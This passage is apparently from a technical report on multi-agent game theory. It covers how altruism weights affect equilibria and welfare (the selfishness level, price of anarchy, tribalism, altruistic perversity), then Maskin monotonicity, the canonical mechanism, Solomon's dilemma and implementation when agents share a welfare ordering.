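Defection is dominant in the lowest range and cooperation in the highest. In the middle range, each agent cares enough to cooperate if the other defects, but not if the other cooperates, so its best response is the opposite of the other's action.

Moderate concern thus raises W from 2 to 5, but one agent gets 5 and the other 0. If both had been selfish, each would have got 1, so the outcome is worse than mutual defection when judged by the lowest payoff. The agents also have to settle which of them defects, a problem selfish agents don't have. If they randomise instead, then in one equilibrium each cooperates with probability (3λ − 1)/(2λ + 1). At λ = 1 this is 2/3, and W averages about 5.1.

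### How much concern is enough

Apt and Schäfer define a game's selfishness level as the smallest λ at which some outcome with the highest W is a Nash equilibrium, leaving randomised choices aside. For each best outcome, the λ required is the largest ratio of an agent's gain to the resulting loss in W, taken over all deviations that raise the deviating agent's own payoff. If there are several best outcomes, the level is the smallest λ required by any of them. In the running example, a defector gains 2 and W falls by 1, so the level is 2. A best outcome that is an equilibrium at one λ remains one at every higher λ.

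The selfishness level can fall or rise as a group grows. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for n agents, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises every other agent's payoff by b. The level is then c/(b(n − 1) − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, it is 1 for two agents but only 1/19 for eleven, because each cooperator in the larger group helps ten others. The level rises with group size when agents contribute to a common fund that doubles their contributions and divides the result equally. It is 0.5 for four agents and approaches 1 in very large groups, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what it puts in.

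Some games have no finite selfishness level. Suppose two agents each take a fraction of a common resource, and each earns its fraction multiplied by the fraction left over. W is highest when they take half the resource in total. If an agent takes slightly more than its share of that half, its own gain is roughly proportional to the excess, and the loss in W is proportional to the square of the excess. For any λ, the gain is therefore larger than λ times the loss when the excess is small enough.

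The loss in W can still be tiny. Selfish agents in this game take two-thirds of the resource and reach 89 per cent of the highest W, while agents with λ = 2 take about 55 per cent and reach over 99 per cent. A worse problem is that, at every λ, the game also has an equilibrium in which each agent tries to take everything and both earn nothing. Neither can improve on this by holding back alone, because the other would still use up the whole resource.

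A low selfishness level is therefore no protection against bad equilibria, as two variants of the running example also show:

| Payoffs when one agent defects alone | Selfishness level | Equilibria above that level, without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 2 | both cooperate |
| 7 and 0 | 0.2 | only A defects; only B defects |
| 5 and −4 | 0.4 | both cooperate; both defect |

When the lone cooperator loses 4, mutual cooperation requires a much smaller λ than in the original game, because defecting against a cooperator does more damage. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium for any λ, however large, as it did when the agents cared only about W.

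The selfishness level thus measures how much concern partial implementation requires. Apt and Schäfer also consider the smallest λ at which every equilibrium is a best outcome, which would be the counterpart for full implementation. They find this idea unpromising because that λ is often infinite. In their example, two agents get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. The selfishness level is 0, but both choosing B is an equilibrium at every λ.

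### When partial concern is worse than none

In the previous section's exam example, altruism created a coordination problem. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* also shows that agents that care somewhat about others but more about themselves can produce a lower W than selfish agents would, even without a coordination problem.

An example with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Agent A can help agent B or not, and B can work carefully or carelessly. A's payoff is listed first.

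| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 7, 7 | 0, 11 |
| **A doesn't help** | 8, 4 | 1, 2 |

If both agents are selfish, A never helps, because helping always lowers its payoff by 1. Without help, B does better by being careful, so W is 12.

Suppose each agent gives the other's payoff half the weight of its own, so that λ = 1. Helping a careful B lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 3, which A counts as 1.5. Helping a careless B is worth even more to A, so A always helps. But since B can rely on help, being careless raises its payoff by 4 and lowers A's by 7, which B counts as only 3.5. B is therefore careless, and W falls to 11. This is the only equilibrium, so the fall in W isn't a coordination failure.

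If both cared only about W, A would help, B would be careful, and W would be 14. Welfare therefore falls from 12 to 11 and then rises to 14 as concern increases. A developer who tested only a modest increase in λ could conclude that social preferences were harmful, and testing only the two extremes would miss the fall to 11.

### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists measure how bad equilibria can get with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. When players have payoffs instead of costs, it is the highest possible W divided by W in the worst equilibrium. The price of anarchy for a class of games is the largest value among the games in that class. The price of stability is the same ratio with the best equilibrium in place of the worst.

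In the Prisoner's Dilemma the price of anarchy is 6/2 = 3 for selfish agents and 1 once λ exceeds 2, so concern for others helps. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, found that this doesn't hold in general. They report these values for agents that all have the same α:

| Class of games | Price of anarchy | Selfish agents | Agents that care only about the total |
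|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cost sharing among n agents | n/(1 − α) | n | unlimited |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one resource each from a common list | 4/(3 + α) | 4/3 | 1 |

In a congestion game, agents choose resources such as roads, and each resource becomes slower as more agents use it. "Linear" means the delay grows in a straight line with the number of users. Chen and colleagues credit both congestion formulas to Caragiannis and colleagues. The formula in the last row applies only to equilibria in which agents don't randomise.

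Cost sharing gives the simplest example of why altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse. Ten agents each use one of two facilities, and the users of a facility split its cost equally. One facility costs 1 and the other costs 20. Suppose all ten use the expensive one and pay 2 each. A selfish agent would switch to the other facility and pay 1, but the remaining nine would then pay 20 between them instead of 18. An agent that gives others' costs half the weight of its own counts that extra 2 as 1, which cancels its saving, so it has no reason to switch. All ten using the expensive facility is therefore an equilibrium, with a total cost of 20 when it could be 1.

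If the agents care only about the total cost, they can all stay at the expensive facility in equilibrium, however much it costs. A lone agent that moves to the cheap one always adds 1 to the total, because the group then pays for both facilities. The total falls only if every agent moves.

Chen and colleagues constructed a three-agent congestion game with the same flaw. If each agent takes its short route, no agents share a resource and the total delay is 9. If all three take their long routes, which overlap, the total is 27. An agent that switches alone to its short route cuts its own delay from 9 to 8, but adds 1 to the delay of the other two. A selfish agent would switch, but an agent that cares only about the total sees no benefit, so the outcome with three times the necessary delay is an equilibrium.

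Concern for those left behind keeps agents in these arrangements, which selfish agents would leave. Greater concern can therefore make the worst equilibrium worse, even though it tends to improve the best one. For linear congestion games, Chen and colleagues prove that the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + α), a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

Altruism doesn't affect the bound for valid utility games, in which each agent's payoff is at least what it adds to W and contributions to W have diminishing returns. In an example from Chen and colleagues, W is the number of sites covered. The first agent can cover site 1 or site 2, and the second can cover site 1 or do nothing. If the first covers site 1 and the second does nothing, W is 1, and neither agent can raise it alone. W reaches 2 only if both agents switch.

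Rahn and Schäfer (2013), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, looked for what separates the games that altruism affects from those it doesn't. They consider games in which each agent bears the cost that its presence adds to the total. The total without the agent depends only on the others' choices, so an agent that minimises its own cost also minimises the total, given those choices. Giving the agent a social weight therefore doesn't change its behaviour. Altruism changes behaviour only when an agent's own cost differs from the cost it imposes, as on a congested road, where each driver slows down the others.

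Altruism helps in the class in the last row of the table, where each agent picks a single resource from the same list, as when jobs choose between machines. Agents that care only about total delay always reach the best outcome if they don't randomise, but the gain can disappear if they do. When ten agents each pick one of ten identical machines at random, the expected total delay is 19 instead of the best possible 10, and picking at random is an equilibrium at every level of altruism.

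### Concern for some agents only

An agent may also care fully about some agents and not at all about others, for example if a developer trained its agents to help each other but not other developers' agents. *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* (Han, Soloviev and Wang, 2019) studies agents that each minimise the total cost of their own group. In linear routing games, the price of anarchy is 2.5 for selfish agents, 3 for agents that care about everyone and 4 for agents divided into groups.

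Han and colleagues explain the effect with a game in which agents join one of two cliques and benefit from friends in the same clique. In the game's bad equilibrium, an agent would gain 2 from friends in the other clique by switching, but it stays because it and a member of its own group would each lose 1. A fully altruistic agent would switch because it would also count the benefits to its new companions, while a selfish agent would switch for its own net gain.

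### Altruists in a mostly selfish population

The bounds above compare equilibria with the best possible outcome. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) instead compares a population that includes altruists with an entirely selfish one. In its model, each member of a large population chooses to cooperate or defect. Selfish members maximise their own payoffs, and altruists choose whichever action would raise average welfare. Altruistic perversity occurs when the worst equilibrium with altruists has lower welfare than the best equilibrium without them.

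Hill and colleagues prove that this can happen only if there are enough altruists and welfare is a convex function of the share of agents that cooperate, meaning that the curve bends upwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the curve is convex when the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to more than those of a lone defector and a lone cooperator. The standard payoffs don't meet this condition, since 3 + 1 is less than 5 + 0. With these payoffs, altruists always cooperate, and any number of them helps. If half the population is altruistic, average welfare rises from 1 to 2.25.

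Their perverse example has payoffs of 21 for mutual cooperation, 20 for mutual defection, 22 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator. A selfish population defects and averages 20. Introducing a few cooperators lowers the average, because they mostly meet defectors and lose far more than the defectors gain. The average falls to a minimum of about 16 when 47 per cent cooperate, then rises to 21 when everyone does.

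If altruists make up less than 47 per cent of the population, they defect like everyone else and do no harm. With a larger share, there is an equilibrium where welfare is at its lowest. Altruists there have no reason to change, because a tiny move in either direction has no effect on welfare. In this equilibrium, the population does 20 per cent worse than if everyone were selfish.

A slight increase in cooperation would make every altruist want to cooperate, so that equilibrium looks fragile, but the shift may not restore the loss. With the same payoffs, if 60 per cent of the population are altruists and all of them cooperate, cooperators get 13, defectors get 21.2, and the average is 16.3. No altruist wants to defect, because at this level of cooperation one more defection lowers the average. The altruists would have to defect together to get back to 20. Universal cooperation among altruists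 gives a higher average than an entirely selfish population only if altruists make up more than 94 per cent of the population.

### Worst cases and typical behaviour

A price of anarchy of 3 means that some game in the class has an equilibrium three times as costly as the best outcome, or that games in the class come arbitrarily close to this ratio. It doesn't measure how common such games are or how often agents in them would reach that equilibrium. For example, the ten agents at the expensive facility would also be in equilibrium if they all used the cheap one.

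*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) offers one way to judge when harm is likely. Its main results concern symmetric games in which everyone gives the same weight to others and that weight rises gradually. If the equilibrium strategies are stable throughout, payoffs rise or stay the same. If they are definitely unstable, payoffs fall. Roughly, a strategy is stable if agents that switch one after another to a nearby strategy lose on average by switching.

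One of Milchtaich's examples is a large population contributing to a public good. In equilibrium, one more unit of contributions brings just enough benefit, given how much people care about others, to justify its cost. If people care more, a smaller benefit is enough. When returns diminish, contributions have to rise to reach that smaller benefit, so the public good grows. When returns increase, contributions have to fall to reach it, so greater concern for others means less of the public good. But the equilibrium with increasing returns is unstable, because if contributions rise slightly above it, everyone wants to contribute more.

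This is reassuring for a developer who gives the same λ to every agent in a symmetric system and raises it gradually. It doesn't cover the population with 60 per cent altruists, whose members have different weights, or the example with A's help and B's carelessness, where the agents have different roles and choices. The result also depends on the definition of stability. Milchtaich shows that in a standard model of adjustment, where strategies that earn more than average spread through the population, an equilibrium can be stable even though greater altruism makes everyone in it worse off.

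## Maskin's theorem and the monotonicity condition

The last two sections kept the rules of each game fixed and changed what the agents want. Maskin's theorem takes the agents' preferences as given and identifies the social choice rules that a designer who doesn't know the state can fully implement by choosing the rules of the game. According to *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026), most if not all of the research on full implementation assumes that agents maximise their own gain. But Maskin's proofs use only each agent's ranking of the outcomes, so they apply whatever the agents' goals are, provided that every agent knows the state.

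### When an outcome falls in nobody's ranking

An agent's lower contour set for an outcome a contains everything the agent likes no better than a. With u as the agent's payoff and θ as the state, agent i's set is

L_i(a, θ) = {b : u_i(a, θ) ≥ u_i(b, θ)}

In state 1 of the energy authority's problem, for example, Alice ranks gas first, then oil, coal and nuclear. Her lower contour set for oil contains oil, coal and nuclear. If this set loses no members when the state changes, oil has not fallen in her ranking relative to any other fuel.

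A social choice rule F satisfies Maskin monotonicity if desirable outcomes stay desirable whenever this is true for every agent:

if a ∈ F(θ) and L_i(a, θ) ⊆ L_i(a, θ′) for every agent i, then a ∈ F(θ′)

A rule can therefore drop *a* only if some agent who used to like *a* at least as much as another outcome *b* now prefers *b*. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025), a paper on mechanisms for learning agents, calls this agent the "whistle-blower" or "test agent". The authority's rule drops oil when the state changes from 1 to 2, and monotonicity permits this because oil falls from second to last in Alice's ranking.

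If a mechanism fully implements a rule F, then F is monotonic, however many agents there are. Suppose a is desirable in state θ. Then some equilibrium in θ produces a. Since no agent gains by changing only its own choice, every outcome agent i could reach that way lies in its lower contour set L_i(a, θ). Now suppose the state changes to θ′, and every agent's lower contour set for a keeps all its members. The mechanism is the same, so each agent can still reach the same outcomes, and it still prefers none of them to a. The old choices are therefore an equilibrium in θ′ too, and full implementation requires a to be desirable there.

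In Alice and Bob's grid, for instance, oil stops being an equilibrium outcome in state 2 because Alice can switch the outcome to nuclear, which she now prefers to oil.

Familiar voting rules fail the condition. Suppose seven voters choose the option with the most first places. Three voters rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a, and two rank c > b > a. Option a wins with three first places to two each for b and c. If the last two voters swap b and c, b wins with four. But a is still first for three voters and last for four, so any equilibrium that elected a before the swap remains an equilibrium after it. Maskin and Sjostrom report that if voters may hold any strict ranking of three or more options, no mechanism can implement this rule even weakly. The same is true of the Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking.

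Majority voting between two options is monotonic. The rule that accepts every outcome unless some other outcome is better for everybody is also monotonic, but it usually accepts too many outcomes to give much guidance. If a rule must always pick a single outcome, can pick any of at least three outcomes, and agents may hold any strict rankings, only dictatorship is monotonic.

### Solomon's judgement

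In the biblical story, two women each claim to be the mother of a baby, and King Solomon must decide between them. Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, calls the women Ann and Beth and writes out the rankings that the story implies. In the table, a woman's name means that she gets the baby, and "cut" means that Solomon cuts it in half.

| | Ann, best to worst | Beth, best to worst |
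|---|---|---|
| **Ann is the mother** | Ann, Beth, cut | Beth, cut, Ann |
| **Beth is the mother** | Ann, cut, Beth | Beth, Ann, cut |

Each woman most wants the baby for herself. Failing that, the mother would rather the other woman took it than see it die, and the impostor would rather it died.

Solomon wants to give the baby to its mother. The outcome "Ann" is at the top of Ann's ranking in both rows, and it rises from last to second in Beth's ranking when the mother is Beth instead of Ann. Since it falls in neither ranking, monotonicity requires it to stay desirable when Beth is the mother, but Solomon's rule then gives the baby to Beth. Any choices that give Ann the baby in equilibrium when she is the mother are also an equilibrium when she is the impostor, so no mechanism fully implements his rule in Nash equilibrium.

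*The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) describes Solomon's procedure as a mechanism. Each woman says who the mother is. If they agree, Solomon gives the baby to the woman they name, and if they disagree, he cuts it in two. Suppose Ann is the mother. Whatever Ann says, Beth does better by naming herself, because she gets the baby if Ann also names Beth, and otherwise the baby dies, which Beth prefers to Ann having it. Ann's best response is to name Beth and save the baby. The only equilibrium therefore gives the baby to the impostor, and the same is true if Beth is the mother.

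Solomon reached the right result because he broke his own rules. Once Ann gave way, both women had named Beth as the mother, but he gave the baby to Ann. Artemov points out that this worked only because the women were shortsighted. If both had known he would change the rules, each would have named the other as the mother.

### When payoffs change but rankings don't

Maximising the sum of payoffs fails for a more basic reason. Suppose three selfish agents must accept either x or y. The table shows which outcome each agent prefers and by how much.

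| | A | B | C | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | x, by 1 | x, by 1 | y, by 1 | x, by 1 |
| **State 2** | x, by 1 | x, by 1 | y, by 5 | y, by 3 |

The best outcome changes from x to y, but nobody's ranking changes. Any mechanism with x and y as its outcomes therefore has the same equilibria in both states, and at least one state gets the wrong outcome. Asking C how strongly it feels doesn't help, because C will give whatever answer makes y most likely.

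Serrano proves more generally that an implementable rule must be ordinal, meaning that its choice changes only if some agent's ranking does. This holds for any notion of equilibrium that depends only on rankings, so the sum of payoffs still can't be implemented under a stricter notion than Nash's. Maskin and Sjostrom note that the requirement rules out utilitarianism and various forms of egalitarianism. These include many of the social orderings a developer might want, including W itself. A designer can get around this only by offering outcomes, such as payments, that make the strength of agents' preferences affect their rankings.

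### The canonical mechanism

Maskin's sufficiency theorem adds a second condition, no veto power. With n agents, an outcome that at least n − 1 of them rank top must count as desirable:

if u_i(a, θ) ≥ u_i(b, θ) for every outcome b and for every agent i except at most one, then a ∈ F(θ)

With three or more agents, a designer can fully implement any rule that satisfies both conditions. The proof uses one general-purpose design, the canonical mechanism. To see it at work, give Alice and Bob a third consumer, Carol:

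| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | coal, oil, gas, nuclear |
| **State 2** | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | coal, gas, oil, nuclear |

The authority still wants the fuel that everyone ranks first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. In Serrano's version of the mechanism, each consumer announces a fuel, a state and a whole number from 0 upwards. The outcome follows from three rules:

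1. If everyone makes the same announcement (a, θ, 0), and a is desirable in θ, the outcome is a.
2. If all but one agree in this way, the dissenter gets the fuel it names, as long as it would like that fuel no better than a in the state the others report. Otherwise the outcome is a.
3. In every other case, whoever announces the highest number gets the fuel they name. In a tie, the one who comes first on a fixed list wins.

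Suppose the true state is 2, but all three announce (oil, state 1, 0). Rule 1 gives them oil, which Alice likes least. She can gain by dissenting and asking for nuclear, which rule 2 allows because it would be her worst fuel in state 1, and which is her favourite in state 2. The false consensus is therefore not an equilibrium. Alice can't get gas by dissenting, because in state 1 she prefers gas to oil and would ask for it even if the others' report were true. Carol could also break the consensus by asking for gas, which she likes less than oil in state 1 and more in state 2.

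Nobody has a reason to dissent from a true consensus. If all three announce (gas, state 2, 0), Alice can get only coal or oil by dissenting, Bob only coal or nuclear, and Carol only oil or nuclear. In state 2, each prefers gas to either of those alternatives.

### Why the two conditions are enough

Let θ* be the true state, and let a be any outcome that is desirable in that state. If everyone announces (a, θ*, 0), an agent j that deviates alone can obtain only outcomes in L_j(a, θ*) under rule 2, and it prefers none of these to a. Every desirable outcome is therefore an equilibrium outcome. This half of the proof does not require monotonicity or the no-veto-power condition.

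It remains to show that no equilibrium has an undesirable outcome. Suppose everyone announces (a, θ, 0) in an equilibrium under rule 1, where θ may differ from the true state θ*. Agent j could obtain any outcome in L_j(a, θ) by dissenting. Because j doesn't gain by dissenting, it likes none of these outcomes better than a in the true state, so L_j(a, θ) ⊆ L_j(a, θ*). This holds for every agent, and rule 1 requires a to be desirable in θ, so a is also desirable in θ* by monotonicity.

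In an equilibrium under rule 2, any agent other than the dissenter could break the remaining consensus by announcing a high enough number, which would trigger rule 3 and give that agent its favourite outcome. Under rule 3, every agent could get its favourite outcome the same way. Since no agent gains by deviating in equilibrium, all the agents, or all but one, must already have their favourite outcome, so that outcome is desirable by the no-veto-power condition.

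In the fuel example, no two consumers share a favourite fuel in either state. Rules 2 and 3 therefore have no pure-strategy equilibrium, and the mechanism always delivers the right fuel.

With three or more agents, no veto power also holds automatically in settings with money or another private good that every agent wants more of. Each agent's favourite outcome gives all of the good to that agent, so no two agents share a favourite. Monotonicity alone is therefore necessary and sufficient for Nash implementation in these settings.

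### Rules that give an agent a veto

Some sensible rules give agents a veto, and a designer can still implement many of them. An example is the rule that selects every outcome that all agents like at least as much as a fixed status quo. If two of three agents rank an outcome first but the third prefers the status quo, the rule rejects that outcome and so violates the no-veto-power condition.

The canonical mechanism still implements this rule. Under rule 2, a dissenter can always obtain the status quo, because the dissenter is supposed to like the consensus outcome at least as much. The dissenter therefore likes any equilibrium outcome at least as much as the status quo. That outcome is also everyone else's favourite, so it is acceptable to all. Under rule 3, an equilibrium outcome must be everyone's favourite.

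Other rules require a change to the mechanism. Maskin and Sjostrom discuss an example in which three agents choose among a, b and c. A majority decides between a and b, and c is desirable only if all three rank it first. Suppose everyone reports that agent 3 ranks the options b, a, c and that the other two prefer a to b, so the outcome is a. Rule 2 lets agent 3 switch the outcome to c, because c is below a in its reported ranking. But suppose agent 3 really ranks the options b, c, a, and the others rank c first. Agent 3 can get only a or c, so it asks for c, and the others have no reason to deviate because they get their favourite. This equilibrium has an undesirable outcome, since agent 3 doesn't rank c first.

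The remedy is to stop agent 3 from obtaining c when it dissents from that consensus. Maskin and Sjostrom call c an "awkward" outcome for agent 3. Removing awkward outcomes gives agents fewer ways to expose a false consensus, so the rule has to satisfy a stronger form of monotonicity that uses only the remaining outcomes. The rule in this example satisfies it, and a mechanism that implements the rule exists.

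With three or more agents, monotonicity alone is not always sufficient, and no veto power is stronger than necessary. *Nash Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1990) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Sjöström later gave an equivalent condition that is easier to check. His procedure removes problematic outcomes in stages, because removing some can make others problematic. Novikov also credits V. I. Danilov with a complete characterisation, although Maskin and Sjöström note that Danilov's condition is necessary only if the range of possible preferences is wide enough.

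### Why two agents are harder than three

If one of three agents disagrees with the other two, the mechanism can treat that agent as the dissenter and limit what it obtains, but if there are only two agents and they disagree, either could be lying.

A mechanism for two agents therefore needs an outcome for each disagreement that rewards neither possible liar. Suppose a is desirable in state θ and a′ in state θ′, and agent 1 acts as it would in θ while agent 2 acts as it would in θ′. The resulting outcome b must satisfy two inequalities:

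u_1(a′, θ′) ≥ u_1(b, θ′) and u_2(a, θ) ≥ u_2(b, θ)

If the true state is θ′, agent 1 is the one deviating, and the first inequality ensures that it doesn't gain. If the true state is θ, the second does the same for agent 2.

Alice and Bob's original grid has outcomes of this kind. If Alice acts as in state 1 and Bob as in state 2, they get coal. Alice prefers gas to coal in state 2, and Bob prefers oil to coal in state 1, so neither gains by causing this disagreement. If they do the reverse, they get nuclear, which Alice likes less than oil in state 1 and Bob likes less than gas in state 2.

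Moore and Repullo also found a necessary and sufficient condition for two agents, as did Dutta and Sen (1991) in *A necessary and sufficient condition for two persons Nash implementation*. In most economic settings a suitable penalty exists, because the designer can withhold goods from both agents. If the agents can rank the outcomes in any strict order, however, only dictatorships can be implemented without ever choosing an outcome that both agents like less than another.

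The proof first shows that, for any outcome a, one of the two agents can reach a whatever the other does. Otherwise, some pair of choices would produce another outcome x, and neither agent could reach a by changing only its own choice. Those choices would be an equilibrium when both agents rank a first and x second, even though both prefer a. The proof then shows that the same agent can reach every outcome. If one agent could always reach a and the other could always reach a different outcome b, there would be no equilibrium when each ranks its own outcome highest. One agent can therefore reach every outcome whatever the other does, which makes it a dictator.

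Bargaining between two agents poses a similar difficulty. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) cites Hannu Vartiainen's proof that no bargaining solution can be efficient, symmetric between the two parties and implementable in Nash equilibrium. The compromise rule the paper studies also fails monotonicity.

### Settling for almost the right outcome

Monotonicity is much less restrictive if the designer will accept getting the right outcome with probability just below one. In virtual implementation, the mechanism delivers a lottery arbitrarily close to the desired outcome. Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen, and independently Hitoshi Matsushima, showed that with three or more agents, this is possible for every rule that depends only on how agents rank lotteries, provided no agent is indifferent among all the outcomes.

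The method gives every outcome at least a tiny probability. Suppose some agent switches from preferring c to preferring b when the state changes. The designer can let this agent move a little probability from c to b, whether or not either is the desirable outcome. The agent would have refused this change in the old state but welcomes it in the new one, so it can act as a whistle-blower. The slightly altered rule is therefore monotonic. It also satisfies no veto power, because no lottery that includes every outcome is anyone's favourite. Maskin's theorem then guarantees that some mechanism implements the altered rule.

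Serrano constructs a two-agent mechanism of this kind for Solomon. If both women consistently name Ann, she gets the baby with probability 1 − ε, and Solomon cuts it with probability ε, where ε can be as small as he likes. Beth can object, which halves the chance of cutting and gives Ann the baby more often. If Beth is the impostor, she would rather the baby died than went to Ann, so she doesn't object. If Beth is the mother, she does object, and the false consensus breaks down. The rest of the mechanism, which includes a threat to kill everyone if the women's main reports disagree, makes truthful reporting the only equilibrium.

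Even with truthful reports, Solomon has to cut the baby with probability ε. Artemov objects that the women or the public may refuse to let him do it. If they foresee that, the mechanism fails. Artemov's alternative always gives the baby to its mother, but after a short delay. It assumes that if the baby is going to the other woman, the mother prefers a shorter delay and the impostor a longer one. Small changes in the delay can then reveal a false report, much as changes in probability do in Serrano's mechanism.

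Lotteries don't help with the example of x and y. C wants y to be as likely as possible whether it prefers y by 1 or by 5, so its ranking of lotteries between the two is the same in both states. With a third outcome, C's ranking of lotteries could show how strong its preference for y over x is relative to its other preferences. But multiplying all of C's payoffs by five would still leave that ranking unchanged.

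### Doing without integer games

Economists have long criticised integer games like Rule 3 of the canonical mechanism. If agents want different outcomes, whoever loses would always have done better by naming a higher number. The game then has no pure-strategy equilibrium, and the proof depends on this to rule out bad outcomes. But agents in this game would still have to act, and the theory doesn't predict how.

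A modulo game limits the numbers to a finite range. With three agents, each names 1, 2 or 3, and the remainder when the total is divided by 3 determines who chooses the outcome. The finite range brings back bad equilibria if agents can randomise. In state 1 of the fuel example, suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each report the state truthfully, name their favourite fuel and pick a number at random. Each then has a one-in-three chance of choosing the fuel whatever number it picks, and no one can restore a consensus alone. This is an equilibrium, and they get gas, nuclear or coal with equal probability, but never oil.

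Serrano defends integer games as a method of proof. The canonical mechanism shows which rules a designer can implement, and a particular application can use something simpler. Maskin also adapted the mechanism to cover agents who randomise, though the new version still uses an integer game. As Maskin and Sjostrom explain, each agent in the new version says in advance what it would ask for under every possible consensus, so it doesn't have to guess which one will arise.

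Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, remove the integer game in settings with lotteries and payments. They consider rules that select a single outcome in each state, and assume that an agent's utility is its value for the outcome plus any money it receives. They prove that, with two or more agents, a finite mechanism can implement such a rule, even if agents randomise, if and only if the rule is monotonic. Some such restriction is necessary, because Matthew Jackson had found a monotonic rule that no finite mechanism can implement when agents may randomise.

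In the mechanism, each agent reports its own preferences and, separately, everyone's preferences. Its report about itself can challenge the state that others report. If the two conflict in certain ways, the agent can receive an outcome that it would like no better than the original one if the others' report were true, as Alice did when she asked for nuclear. Chen and colleagues design the lotteries and payments so that agents in any unwanted equilibrium would have to report truthfully. Cross-checking the reports then rules out such an equilibrium.

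No money changes hands in equilibrium. If there are at least three agents and the rule is monotonic even without payments, the threatened payments can be as small as the designer likes. The mechanism still works if agents are slightly uncertain about the state. Staged mechanisms (described in a later section) and some mechanisms that rely on agents' honesty can implement rules that aren't monotonic. But Chen and colleagues point to earlier results showing that mechanisms that rely on stricter notions of equilibrium can implement only monotonic rules if the implementation has to withstand such uncertainty.

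Payments also make it possible to choose between x and y by the sum of payoffs. Suppose C can have y instead of x if it pays 3. It would refuse in state 1, where y is worth only 1 more than x, and accept in state 2, where y is worth 5 more. C's ranking of outcomes with payments attached therefore changes between the states. If everyone falsely reports state 1, C can expose the false report by offering to pay 3 for y. If everyone falsely reports state 2, C can expose it by accepting 3 to have x instead, which it would refuse if the report were true.

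The rule is now monotonic, so the finite mechanism can implement it, with no payments in equilibrium. The agents can remain selfish, but they have to value money or a substitute such as computing time. An offer to pay also shows only how much y is worth to C in money. That value identifies the outcome with the highest W only if a unit of money adds the same amount to every agent's payoff.

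## What Maskin's conditions require when agents share the ordering

Maskin's theorem holds whatever the agents' goals are, so it also covers agents that all rank outcomes by the same W. The rule to implement then selects whichever outcomes have the highest W in each state. (The derivations for shared orderings below are ours. The general theorems they draw on are not.)

### Both conditions hold automatically

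If an outcome *a* is best in state θ, every agent ranks it first, so every agent's lower contour set for *a* contains all outcomes. If the state changes to θ′ and none of these sets loses a member, they still contain all outcomes, so *a* still has the highest W and the rule still selects it. The rule is therefore monotonic.

No veto power holds because each agent's ranking is the social ordering. If all agents but one rank *a* first, then at least one agent does, so *a* is first in the social ordering.

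With three or more agents, the canonical mechanism therefore fully implements the best outcome. Letting one agent choose is far simpler and also works for any number of agents, because the chooser picks an outcome with the highest W and the others' actions have no effect. This is a dictatorship, which was the unwelcome result in several of the impossibility theorems for agents that disagree, but it is harmless here because the dictator wants exactly what the rule selects.

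Both proofs use only what the agents rank first, so the conditions would still hold if the agents disagreed about the rest of the ranking. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the equilibria depend partly on how the agents rank the outcomes where only one of them defects.

### Why undesigned games still have bad equilibria

Whiff and Poof share an ordering, and their rule satisfies both of Maskin's conditions, yet they can get stuck in an equilibrium worth 6 when an outcome worth 10 is available. Maskin's theorem guarantees only that some mechanism has no bad equilibria, and the two separate buttons that Whiff and Poof use were not chosen for that property.

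The two games differ in what one agent can achieve alone. When neither agent pushes, Whiff can only lower the result from 6 to 0. In the canonical mechanism, an agent can break a false consensus by dissenting, and any agent can then obtain any outcome by naming a high enough number. More generally, a game between agents with a shared ordering has no bad pure-strategy equilibria exactly when, for every combination of choices that falls short of the best, some agent can raise W by changing only its own choice.

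The mechanism must also be able to carry out what it selects. If Whiff's choice operates both buttons, the result is 10. If Whiff can only announce "both push" and Poof still controls its own button, the announcement is only advice, and it is still an equilibrium for both agents to ignore it. A developer that runs every agent could give one of them control over the rest. If the agents have separate owners, those owners would first have to agree, and they may have good reasons to refuse.

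### Differences in intensity become differences in ranking

When the strength of C's preference for y over x rose from 1 in state 1 to 5 in state 2, the best outcome changed, but no selfish agent's ranking of the outcomes changed.

If all three agents value W, they all rank x first in state 1 and y first in state 2, so any of them can make the choice and no money is needed. The strength of C's original preference is now a fact about the world that changes everyone's ranking.

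In this example, letting A choose can work even if A also cares about its own payoff. Suppose A maximises its own payoff plus λW. In state 2, choosing y lowers A's own payoff by 1 and raises W by 3, so A prefers y when λ exceeds 1/3. In state 1, A prefers x at any λ. Letting A choose therefore works for every λ above 1/3. Letting C choose would not work at λ = 1/2, because C would still prefer y in state 1.

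All this assumes that the agents know how much x and y matter to everyone affected. Training an agent to care about C's payoff doesn't enable it to measure that payoff, and if it has to ask C's owner, the owner still has the same reason to exaggerate.

### A misaligned minority

Now suppose that up to m of the n agents have other preferences, of any kind. The agents know which ones these are and what they want, but the designer doesn't, so the state now includes these facts as well as the payoffs. The rule still selects the outcomes with the highest W. Both of Maskin's conditions hold if

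n ≥ 3 and 2m < n

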